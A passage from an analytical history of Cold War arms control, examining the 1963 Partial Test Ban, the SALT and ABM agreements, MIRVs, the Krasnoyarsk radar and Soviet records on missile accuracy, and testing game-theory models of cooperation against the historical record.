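Changes of leader are harder to interpret. A new leader may want different things, which fits deadlock, or may have the same aims but fear the rival less, which fits a spiral. According to a summary by New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can itself make arms control possible. A treaty signed soon after a succession is therefore not enough to show that the previous leader preferred to race.

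Since a government's preferences can also differ from one weapon to another, each agreement needs its own test.

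## Why did a partial test ban succeed and a full ban fail?

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Supporters hoped a full ban would slow the arms race, because designers who cannot test a new warhead cannot be sure it works. In 1963 the three governments settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed underground tests, and they continued to conduct them.

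### The moratorium of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a test series, and an American series was about to begin. President Eisenhower was furious. He went ahead with the American tests and ordered extra ones in case a pause followed.

McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, finds the Soviet offer puzzling because a halt would have preserved the United States' lead in warhead technology. State Department analysts suggested at the time that Moscow probably saw a ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb at little sacrifice to itself. Burr and Montford (2003) summarise the analysts' letter in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*.

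In August, Washington agreed to pause testing. All three powers hurried through more tests before the pause began. From early November, the superpowers stopped testing for almost three years, apart from some American experiments with yields of less than a pound of TNT.

No inspections took place during the pause. In April 1961 American intelligence judged that Moscow had probably not cheated, because exposure would have done it too much political harm. Officials still worried. Robert Komer, a White House aide, wrote in May that the military case for testing rested less on what the United States would gain than on the growing risk of secret Soviet tests. A government in a stag hunt reasons this way when it has little trust in the other side. In June, after a hostile meeting with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna, President Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question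 was how to leave the talks so that Moscow would seem to blame.

Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. A Soviet diplomat told an American colleague that Moscow was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to the more advanced American weapons programme. Testing first also gave the Soviet Union a short head start. Kennedy wanted his first test in reply to exceed 100 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT), but the test his officials could arrange for 15 September yielded only 2.6 kilotons. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet bomb of 50,000 kilotons.

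### Why underground tests were harder to detect

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces sound waves, an electromagnetic pulse and radioactive debris that the wind carries across borders. American acoustic sensors picked up the Soviet test of 1 September almost at once. When a bomb explodes deep underground, the rock normally traps the debris, and the main signal that reaches distant instruments is a tremor that can look like a small earthquake.

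In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. A few months later, American scientists analysed a new series of US underground tests and told Eisenhower that the limit for underground tests should be nearer 20 kilotons. Soviet negotiators called the new data a diversion.

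The Soviet side was right to object. Burr and Montford explain that the US Air Force office responsible for the revision had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The work was so secret that the Americans did not find the mistake for several years. Meanwhile, Albert Latter of RAND had calculated that a country could cheat by setting off a test in a huge cavity, which would muffle it. In theory, this could make a 100-kiloton explosion look like half a kiloton, though hiding even a 10-kiloton test would have required a hole of about a million cubic metres.

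In 1960 American officials proposed sending inspectors to look for secret tests at the sites of a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, or about 20 a year, which implies a total of about 100. Suppose that five of these tremors were secret tests, that inspectors chose sites at random, and that they always recognised a test site. The table shows their chance of catching at least one test, and how that chance changes if the true number of tremors is only 50.

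| Inspections a year | 100 unidentified tremors | 50 unidentified tremors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 28% |
| 7 | 31% | 55% |
| 20 | 68% | 93% |

Halving the number of suspicious tremors improves the odds of catching a secret test nearly as much as doubling a small inspection quota, so overestimating the number of earthquakes made every Soviet offer look worse than it was. The real odds could have been higher, because intelligence would have guided the choice of sites, or lower, because inspectors might have found nothing even at the right site.

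### How many inspections?

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No number named | None |

Most of these figures come from the documents in Burr and Montford, but those for November 1961 and February 1963 come from a chronology in Time. Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five inspections, so at their closest the two sides were two apart.

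A misunderstanding made the last round of talks worse. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting the principle of inspection. He said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that Washington would accept two to four visits a year. Dean denied it, and his interpreter backed him. According to an interview held by the broadcaster WGBH, two American science advisers had also discussed numbers informally with Soviet scientists, and Khrushchev resented the failure that followed. By March 1963 he was telling the British ambassador that he would add "not a single one".

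Khrushchev's stated reason was espionage. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This admission of weakness is more believable than a boast would be, though memoirs are often self-serving. The risk of espionage was real, since Eisenhower had told his advisers in 1959 that getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union was one of the attractions of a treaty.

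### Kennedy's speech and Osgood's strategy

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the superpowers close to war, made both Kennedy and Khrushchev keener on an agreement. The following spring, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev accepted a proposal for high-level talks in Moscow. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June 1963 in a speech at American University. He called for easing Cold War tensions and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

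According to Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, the Soviet authorities responded by ending their jamming of the broadcast, printing the full text in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*, and pausing their own tests without announcing it. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text by 25 July. Over the following months, both sides announced cuts in military spending and in the production of bomb material.

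The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these months "the Kennedy experiment" and considered them a successful trial of a strategy devised by the psychologist Charles Osgood. Osgood thought that rivals who copied each other's hostile moves might also copy friendly ones. According to The Harvard Crimson (1961), he told students that every Cold War move induced "a corresponding military reaction and a psychological mirror image". His plan, known as GRIT, was for one side to announce a series of small concessions and invite the other to reply in any form it liked. Each concession had to be safe to make even if the other side did not respond. The first side should continue for some time without an answer, and take larger risks only as the other side reciprocated.

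The sequence of June and July 1963 looks much like this, but Kennedy may not have been following Osgood. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reports that Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, did not hear of GRIT until many years later and said that Kennedy planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bunn wrote in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, in one entry as a gift from a correspondent in Michigan, but the listings don't show that Kennedy read it.

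The strategy could have worked without Kennedy knowing its name. A more serious problem is that Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before the speech, and Kennedy's aides had informally consulted Soviet officials about it. The United States had also been offering a ban that exempted underground tests, on and off, since 1959. It was Khrushchev who changed his position that summer. Kennedy also gave up little with his suspension, because it came soon after the large American test series of 1962 and still allowed underground tests.

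The Soviet testing halt of March 1958 had conceded just as little, and Eisenhower took it as a trick. It still helped bring about a moratorium, largely because Washington feared looking warlike. The different reception in 1963 suggests that the political setting mattered at least as much as the concession. Etzioni's case therefore shows that small steps can help two governments that are already close to a deal, but it is weak evidence that such steps can bring governments close to one.

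Etzioni thought Washington ended the experiment in the autumn partly because Moscow had begun to offer its own initiatives and the Americans feared losing control. West Germany was also objecting, and an election year was near.

### Fallout, China and West Germany

Public fear of fallout gave both governments a reason to stop atmospheric tests, even if stopping did not slow the arms race. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died. Later research found radioactive strontium from tests in food. In April 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked his advisers whether further refinement of weapons was worth "the moral isolation of the United States". But this public pressure existed throughout the negotiations, so it cannot explain why Khrushchev rejected a ban that exempted underground tests in August 1962 and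 proposed one in July 1963.

The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing fits the timing better. China was close to building a bomb, and Soviet and Chinese leaders were holding bitter talks in Moscow in the same weeks as the test ban negotiations. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the country that refused to cooperate. But Khrushchev did not respond when Harriman hinted at joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme.

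Soviet leaders worried more about a West German bomb, and about an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would take part. Kennedy feared a world of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Each side could therefore value a treaty for its effect on third countries. In the game, this raised R, the payoff from mutual restraint, without requiring either side to trust the other more.

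### What moved underground

Kennedy still had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. They had argued in April 1963 that only energetic testing "in all environments" would give the United States superiority. In August they accepted the treaty on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

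Standard tallies of nuclear tests show how much testing continued:

| | Up to the end of 1962 | From 1963 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 300 | about 730 |
| Soviet Union | about 220 | about 495 |

Before 1963 the superpowers carried out more than four-fifths of their tests above ground or under water. Afterwards nearly all their tests were underground. Together they averaged about 29 tests a year between 1945 and 1962, and about 41 a year between 1963 and 1992. An essay in The New York Review of Books (1970) called the treaty the outstanding example of disarmament talks as "a theater of delusion".

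That is too harsh on a treaty that ended most of the fallout, but it is a fair judgement on the arms race. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* points out that an early total ban could have prevented warheads small enough for several to fit on one missile, which made MIRVs possible.

### Did mistrust defeat the full ban?

In *Anatomy of Mistrust*, the political scientist Deborah Larson (2000) argues that the superpowers missed many chances to control the arms race because of mistrust, although their goals were often compatible. The related article *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* defines a missed opportunity as a case in which both sides would have preferred at least one available alternative to no agreement. It attributes these failures to leaders misjudging their opponents' motives.

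Kennedy and Khrushchev both seem to have preferred some version of a full test ban to continued testing, but they failed to agree on one because of a dispute over a handful of site visits. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues in April 1963 that the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. A year earlier he had advised Kennedy that a full ban would probably favour the United States, because it would slow both sides while the Americans were ahead. Khrushchev had offered to stop all tests under limited inspection.

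But if Kennedy would not go below five inspections and Khrushchev would not go above three, there was no number that both preferred to failure. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough, because other problems remained. The Joint Chiefs could probably have defeated a full ban in the Senate by testifying against it.

Mistrust explains the American half of the failure fairly well. Washington asked for many inspections because it feared secret tests, and a mistake about earthquakes made that fear worse. When the mistake was discovered, Washington asked for fewer inspections. Mistrust, at least in Larson's sense, explains the Soviet half less well, because Khrushchev was largely right about American motives. The inspectors would have collected intelligence, and some American officials wanted them to. To accept the American demand, Khrushchev would have had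 to believe that Washington would never use what it learned, and thinking more clearly about the evidence could not have shown him that in 1963.

### How the readings fare

The test ban record best fits the last section's predictions for the inspection problem. The superpowers banned the tests they could monitor from outside each other's territory, but not those that required on-site inspections. Once they dropped inspections from the talks, they reached agreement within weeks. The prisoner's dilemma also predicts limits where cheating is easy to catch, and American officials worried about cheating, but the Soviets objected to the inspectors themselves.

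The exchange of gestures in 1963 and Komer's memorandum give some support to the stag hunt and the spiral, but neither model explains why the improvement in relations stopped short of a full ban. Deadlock remains plausible despite the friendly atmosphere of that summer. Both militaries gave up atmospheric tests they had wanted, which counts against deadlock over those tests, but each kept the means to develop new warheads. The superpowers went on testing underground for almost three decades, even as detection improved, so at least one of them may have come to want the tests more than the ban.

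## What did SALT and the ABM Treaty restrain?

The test ban set no limit on missiles or on defences against them. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began building an ABM system around Moscow, and Congress voted money for an American one. The 1972 agreements stopped both countries from building more than a token defence, but left them free to put more warheads on their missiles.

### The argument at Glassboro

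Robert McNamara thought a missile defence would speed up the arms race without protecting anybody. If a Soviet defence could stop some of the American missiles meant for a second strike, the United States would need more missiles.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, expects half to survive an attack, and wants 400 warheads to reach their targets. If Moscow deploys 200 interceptors that each stop one warhead, only 300 arrive. To land 400, Washington would need 600 missiles to survive, and so 1,200 in total. Or it could put three warheads on each existing missile. The 500 surviving missiles would then carry 1,500 warheads, and 1,300 would get through, more than three times as many as Washington wanted.

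President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, a 1986 interview, McNamara recalled putting the argument to Kosygin over lunch. He proposed talks on a treaty banning missile defences, and hoped a treaty on offensive weapons would follow. He said Kosygin went red, pounded the table and replied, "Defense is moral; offense is immoral!"

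*Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, an official summary probably written early the next year, describes a calmer Kosygin. He blamed offensive weapons for most of the world's tension and would discuss defences only together with them. McNamara and Johnson replied that they wanted to limit both. McNamara had said in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and this shocked Kosygin, who considered it a commercial approach to the problem. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he again objected that Washington seemed to want limits only on defences. He added that talk of smaller military budgets was academic while the United States was fighting in Vietnam.

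He may have had other reasons. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, writes that Kosygin had no authority from the Politburo to bargain, and that Soviet leaders did not want to negotiate until they had caught up in missiles. A declassified letter in the National Security Archive (1967) records a conversation that August in which the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, hinted to the American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson that the Soviet government had debated the question at length. Dobrynin thought Johnson should have let McNamara make his case to Kosygin in private.

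According to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, by December 1970 Moscow had reversed its position and formally proposed limiting ABMs first and offensive weapons later, the arrangement Kosygin had objected to. McNamara explained the change, in an interview published by the National Security Archive, by saying that the Americans had finally proved their point. But Moscow also had a more selfish motive, because a treaty on defences alone would have held back a technology in which the United States expected to lead, while Soviet missile programmes continued.

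### What the agreements allowed

The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defence. According to a State Department summary, each country could still defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBMs, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept one at a missile field in North Dakota, which it closed in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

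The treaty also restricted large radars. These take years to build, so their construction would be the earliest sign that a country was preparing a national defence. As Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* notes, the two countries agreed not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

The Interim Agreement, signed the same day, covered offensive missiles. The figures below come from an official Defense Department history and, for submarines, from the protocol published by NTI.

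| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Bombers | no limit | no limit |
| Warheads per missile | no limit | no limit |

Neither side could have all of these missiles at once, because it had to retire older missiles to reach its full submarine total.

Both agreements relied on satellites rather than inspectors to verify compliance, and each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

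SALT II, which neither side ratified, replaced the unequal totals with equal ones. President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had agreed on the outline at Vladivostok in November 1974. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* lists ceilings in that outline of 2,400 launchers and bombers and 1,320 MIRVed systems. The final treaty counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles toward the 1,320. No more than 1,200 could be MIRVed missiles, and no more than 820 of those could be ICBMs. The treaty also capped the warheads on each type of missile, at ten for the largest Soviet ICBM.

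### How MIRVs escaped

Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet missile defences and partly because it was a cheap way to add warheads. Kieninger explains that satellites or radar could detect MIRV tests in flight, but could not count the warheads on a missile in its silo. A ban on testing therefore had to come before either side had tested enough to rely on the weapon.

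The first American test took place on 16 August 1968. Johnson's instructions for the coming arms talks left room for a ban, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia a few days after the test delayed the talks, and Richard Nixon succeeded Johnson in January.

In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican, urged Nixon to propose that both countries immediately stop testing MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that this would limit his options. In June Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was to lead the American negotiators, proposed a freeze on both MIRVs and ABMs, called "Stop Where We Are". He warned that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". By then the United States had tested a MIRVed Minuteman, its main ICBM, seven times and planned 21 more tests over the next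 year. Nixon let the tests continue.

In the spring of 1970 each side proposed a MIRV ban that the other was almost certain to refuse. The American proposal banned testing and deployment but required on-site inspections, while the Soviet proposal banned production and deployment but allowed tests. A test ban would have kept the Soviet Union far behind, since it had yet to test a true MIRV. A ban that allowed tests would have let Moscow catch up while Washington had no means of checking what was inside Soviet missiles.

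A test ban did not depend on inspections. An American paper in the National Security Archive concluded that inspecting deployed warheads would "almost certainly not be negotiable", and that a ban should rest on monitoring flight tests. To make monitoring easier, it suggested allowing missile tests only on agreed ranges and after an announcement. The paper also held that Soviet testing of multiple warheads had not yet gone too far for such a ban to work, but the Defense Department disagreed.

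Senior American officials also seem not to have wanted a ban. In July 1970 David Packard, the Deputy Defense Secretary, wrote to Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviets kept a missile defence around Moscow. In 1969 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, had called MIRVs a hedge against Soviet defences. In testimony quoted by the Stimson Center, he said that they could become a subject for negotiation if it turned out that Moscow was not trying to protect its cities. The ABM Treaty largely settled that question in 1972, but the MIRV programme continued.

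Potter (1977) called it a myth that the chance of a verifiable ban on MIRVs had passed by 1970. SALT II gives this view some support, since its rule of counting launchers by type limited deployed MIRVs without inspections. But a complete ban using the same rule would have meant scrapping every missile of a type tested with MIRVs, even those carrying one warhead, and this became a greater sacrifice with each year of deployment.

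### More warheads in the same silos

The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. With one warhead each, they carried 1,000 warheads. It replaced 550 of them with the Minuteman III, which carried three, so the total became

550 × 3 + 450 × 1 = 2,100.

American officials had planned for this. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972) projected that the programme would raise the force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100, and noted that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers. The ceiling on launchers therefore did not stop Washington from building anything it had planned.

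The Soviet Union could do the same on a larger scale. It had 308 silos for its heaviest ICBMs, and by putting ten warheads on each missile, it could deploy 3,080 warheads without building another silo.

In June 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to defend the unequal launcher totals. According to Kieninger, Haig put the American force at about 5,900 warheads on 1,710 missiles, against 3,700 Soviet warheads. But the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVed missiles in 1974 and then added about 500 ICBM warheads a year.

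Counts of long-range warheads, including those on bombers, differ in detail but generally put the American total at 4,000 to 5,000 in 1970 and about 10,000 in 1980. The Soviet total rose from about 2,000 to between 6,000 and 7,000. The number of American missiles hardly changed over the decade.

SALT II would have slowed this growth. If the Soviet Union had filled its quota of 820 MIRVed ICBMs with 308 heavy missiles carrying ten warheads each and 512 lighter ones carrying six each, those missiles would have carried 6,152 warheads. That is a very large number, but some American intelligence projections had expected as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. If those projections were roughly right, the ceiling was a real restraint.

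### Slowing the race or steering it?

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims in arms talks. Some officials want disarmament. Others want stability, or limits on the weapons that make a first strike attractive. Others want advantage, or limits that hold the rival back more than their own side. Maurer finds the last two aims in Nixon's government.

Smith and the Secretary of State, William Rogers, wanted stability and hoped to ban ABMs. Packard and the Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted an advantage. They believed that American electronics and computing would produce a far better missile defence than anything the Soviets could build. Their position on a treaty changed with their estimate of what Congress would pay for:

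| Date | Sites that Laird and Packard expected Congress to fund | What they wanted from a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1969 | All 12 in the new Safeguard system | Permission for all 12 |
| Autumn 1969 | 2, after the Vice President had to break a tie in the Senate | Low limits on both countries |
| 1971 | 4, mostly to protect missile fields | Four American sites for every Soviet one |

They later proposed placing interceptors beside every American missile silo, thousands in all, while the Soviets kept one site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger refused because they had concluded that the Soviets would accept only equal limits.

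Laird and Packard still got some of what they wanted. The treaty allowed test ranges and one working site, though a complete ban would have been easier to verify. It also allowed research on new kinds of defence, short of testing them, and let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. Smith could therefore see the treaty as permanent, while Laird could see it as a way to hold the Soviets back until Congress was more willing to pay. In a later book, *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), Maurer argues that a central purpose of the talks for American leaders was to steer the competition towards American strengths.

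Kissinger made both the cooperative and the competitive case when he briefed members of Congress on 15 June 1972. The National Security Archive quotes him as saying that limiting defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". According to Kieninger, he also told them that the Interim Agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. He said the American lead in warheads would last through the agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

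The strongest evidence of real cooperation is that Laird's plans for unequal ABM limits failed and both countries accepted the same very low limits. Two nationwide defences would have given each country a reason to build more warheads. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* defends the limits on missile defence as a safeguard against surprise attack. It adds that the Soviet lead in missiles was too small for a surprise attack with single-warhead missiles, and that the American lead in warheads offset it.

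Maurer's case is therefore more convincing for offensive missiles than for defences. The United States accepted a ceiling on launchers that it had no plans to exceed, and kept the weapon in which it was ahead out of the agreement. In missile defence it gave up a lead that some of its officials badly wanted to keep, although Congress had already made much of that decision.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

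The ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met privately to discuss complaints. It dealt with several quite successfully in the 1970s. The Americans asked about a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking missiles during tests, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviets complained that shelters over Minuteman silos blocked their satellites' view, and the Americans made the shelters smaller.

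The commission could not settle the dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Under the treaty, new early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland and faced across Soviet territory. Construction began in the late 1970s, and American satellites found the radar in 1983. Moscow insisted that its purpose was to track objects in space. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a Soviet paper in the National Security Archive, answered the charge of a violation by pointing to a new American radar in Greenland.

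Soviet officials knew that their explanation was false. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet arms control official, wrote in an internal note published by the National Security Archive that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. The United States formally called the radar a significant violation in a statement published by FAS (1988). In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Demolition began the following spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

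The radar was probably not the start of a national missile defence. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), Shevardnadze told US Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar, built inland for convenience and to save money. This is plausible because one radar could do little without a large force of interceptors, and nobody could have expected to hide a building thirty storeys high. But the case exposes a weakness in relying on satellites, because the United States found the violation while the radar was under construction and then waited six years for Moscow to admit it.

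### Testing the readings

| Reading | ABM Treaty | SALT limits on offensive missiles |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Good fit: satellites could see launch sites and radars, and the main violation gained Moscow little | Good fit for launchers, poor for MIRVs, since each side could have watched the other's flight tests |
| **Stag hunt** | Partial fit: both gave up a national defence, but some American officials sought a lead | Poor fit: neither would give up MIRVs on terms the other could accept |
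| **Spiral** | Partial fit: the treaty limited a weapon that each feared in the other's hands | Poor fit: MIRVs kept spreading after the treaty had limited the defences they were supposed to beat |
| **Deadlock** | Partial fit: Congress was unwilling to pay for a large defence | Good fit for American MIRVs, poor for Soviet launchers, since Moscow accepted a ceiling during a build-up |
| **Inspection problem** | Good fit: neither side needed inspectors | Explains why they did not ban deployed MIRVs, but not why they did not ban the tests |

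The ABM Treaty does not help much in choosing between the readings, because most of them predict limits on a weapon that is expensive, easy to see and of doubtful value. The MIRV decision is more informative. If Washington had wanted a lead but preferred a ban to a race in which both sides had MIRVs, we would expect it to have pressed for a test ban while it could still verify one. Kissinger's briefing suggests that he preferred the race, since he expected the United States to stay ahead even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs too.

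This preference depended on a forecast that proved wrong. In 1974, the year Soviet MIRVs appeared, Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Soviet preferences are harder to infer. Moscow's 1970 offer left it free to test, which fits deadlock. But a country that was behind would also have refused a test ban if it merely feared that the Americans would keep what they had already learned.

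## What do Soviet records show about Moscow's motives?

Moscow's bargaining positions at the SALT talks fit several motives, and historians have long lacked access to the papers that might show which ones it had. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, reported that post-1963 records of the Defence Ministry and the Communist Party's Central Committee were virtually inaccessible. Historians have had to rely largely on interviews with retired officials and the private papers of one man who worked for the Central Committee.

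### Interviews and notebooks

John Hines, a former US Army officer and Pentagon analyst, began interviewing Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials around 1990. In 1995 BDM, a defence contractor, finished a two-volume study based on the interviews for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American military strength with that of rivals. The National Security Archive published the study in 2009 with a commentary, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). Hines used the same interviews for his doctoral thesis.

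He tried to ask everyone the same questions, to see people alone, and to go back to the best-informed several times, but this did not always work. The study's second volume, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), explains that many of the men disliked tape recorders, so some records are notes or summaries that the interviewer wrote from memory. The interviewer also had to use provocative prompts to get answers to some questions.

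Having just lost the Cold War, the men had reason to remember their own plans as defensive and to blame colleagues for the waste. They also contradicted one another. General Andrian Danilevich, who wrote much of the General Staff's doctrine, said the Soviet Union had relied on pre-emption throughout the 1960s. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former Chief of the General Staff, said pre-emption had become technically possible only very recently. Two generals who had worked together disagreed about how alarmed Moscow was in the early 1980s.

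Hines had a stake in the answers too. He had spent part of the 1980s arguing against Pentagon colleagues who thought Soviet commanders were eager to use nuclear weapons, and he treated his own experience as one check on what the interviewees told him. The most credible parts of the interviews are probably the admissions that reflected badly on the speakers.

The private papers belonged to Vitaly Katayev, the official who wrote that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty. A rocket designer, he joined the Central Committee staff in 1974 and for nearly two decades filled notebooks with technical data on missiles and warheads. The Hoover Institution at Stanford holds ten boxes of his papers, catalogued under the spelling Kataev. Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009) quotes David Hoffman, the journalist who arranged for half of the collection to leave Russia, as warning that the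 papers are neither comprehensive nor systematic. But Katayev wrote down his figures at the time, for use at work, so they are better evidence than recollections. The two sources are not fully independent, since Hines interviewed Katayev, who also helped him arrange other interviews.

### The window of vulnerability

In the late 1970s many American experts feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of America's ICBMs by firing only 210 of its own 1,400. The president would then have lost the only weapons able to hit Soviet silos. He could still destroy Soviet cities, but Moscow would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return, so he might not dare to retaliate. They expected this "window of vulnerability" to open in the early 1980s and close when new American missiles arrived later in the decade.

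A panel known as Team B did much to spread the fear. The Director of Central Intelligence set it up in 1976 to write an alternative to the official estimate of Soviet strategy, and chose members known for being pessimistic about Soviet aims. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

Whether the window existed depended on the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The usual measure is the circular error probable, the radius of the circle around a target within which half the warheads land. Missing by a few hundred metres makes no difference to an attack on a city, so a force meant only for retaliation can be quite inaccurate. But a hardened silo survives unless the warhead lands very close. Accuracy matters more than power here, because the distance at which an explosion destroys a silo grows only with the cube root of its power, so halving the error has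 the same effect as making the bomb eight times as powerful.

If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance r, and its circular error probable is c, its chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at is

**1 − 0.5^((r/c)²).**

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 300 metres, that every warhead works, and that the attacker fires two at each of 1,000 silos.

| Circular error probable | Chance that one warhead destroys the silo | Chance with two | Silos left out of 1,000 |
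|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | 72% | 92% | 80 |
| 280 m | 55% | 80% | 200 |
| 350 m | 40% | 64% | 360 |
| 430 m | 29% | 49% | 510 |
| 700 m | 12% | 22% | 780 |

*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) compares American estimates of missile accuracy with the Soviet figures in Katayev's papers. In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its MIRVed missiles. American intelligence estimated their error at 220 to 280 metres (the first two rows of the table), but the Soviet figures were about 350 to 430 metres (the next two rows). The error in a real attack might have been even larger, because the missiles would have flown 8,000 kilometres or more, compared with about 6,300 in the tests.

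In 1981 American intelligence reported that a well-executed Soviet strike could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991.

Team B had increased the error in estimates of Soviet missile accuracy. The official figure for the first Soviet MIRVed missiles was about 470 metres. After Team B challenged it, estimates generally assumed about 400 metres, but Katayev's papers give 650 to 700.

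The evidence on capability is strong, but Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union wasn't trying to build a first-strike force. It spent heavily on protecting silos, on mobile missiles, and on electronics that would still work after a nuclear attack. It also developed a far more accurate guided warhead, which it considered deploying in the late 1970s but did not. This is good evidence that Moscow gave priority to the survival of its forces. It may still have wanted to be able to destroy American silos, since better accuracy was a main aim of the 1977 improvements, and missiles with an error of 220 metres entered service in 1988.

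Americans feared a capability that Moscow did not have, as the spiral model would predict. The supposed window of vulnerability helped win support for two missiles that could threaten Soviet silos: the MX, a new ICBM, and the Trident II, a more accurate submarine missile.

### Why each side misread the other's silos

Nearly all the Soviet interviewees told Hines they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. One of their reasons was the design of American missile fields.

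From 1964 to 1966 the General Staff buried conventional explosives near working silos to imitate nuclear explosions at ground level. The tests showed that an explosion within a kilometre would usually disable a silo, and in some soils could push the whole structure three metres out of the ground. Soviet planners assumed that the Americans had run similar tests and learned the same thing. Satellite photographs showed American silos that had fairly light covers and stood close to one another and to their control centres. The General Staff concluded that nobody would build such silos for missiles meant to survive an attack, and for the next two decades Soviet officials called American ICBMs "first-strike weapons".

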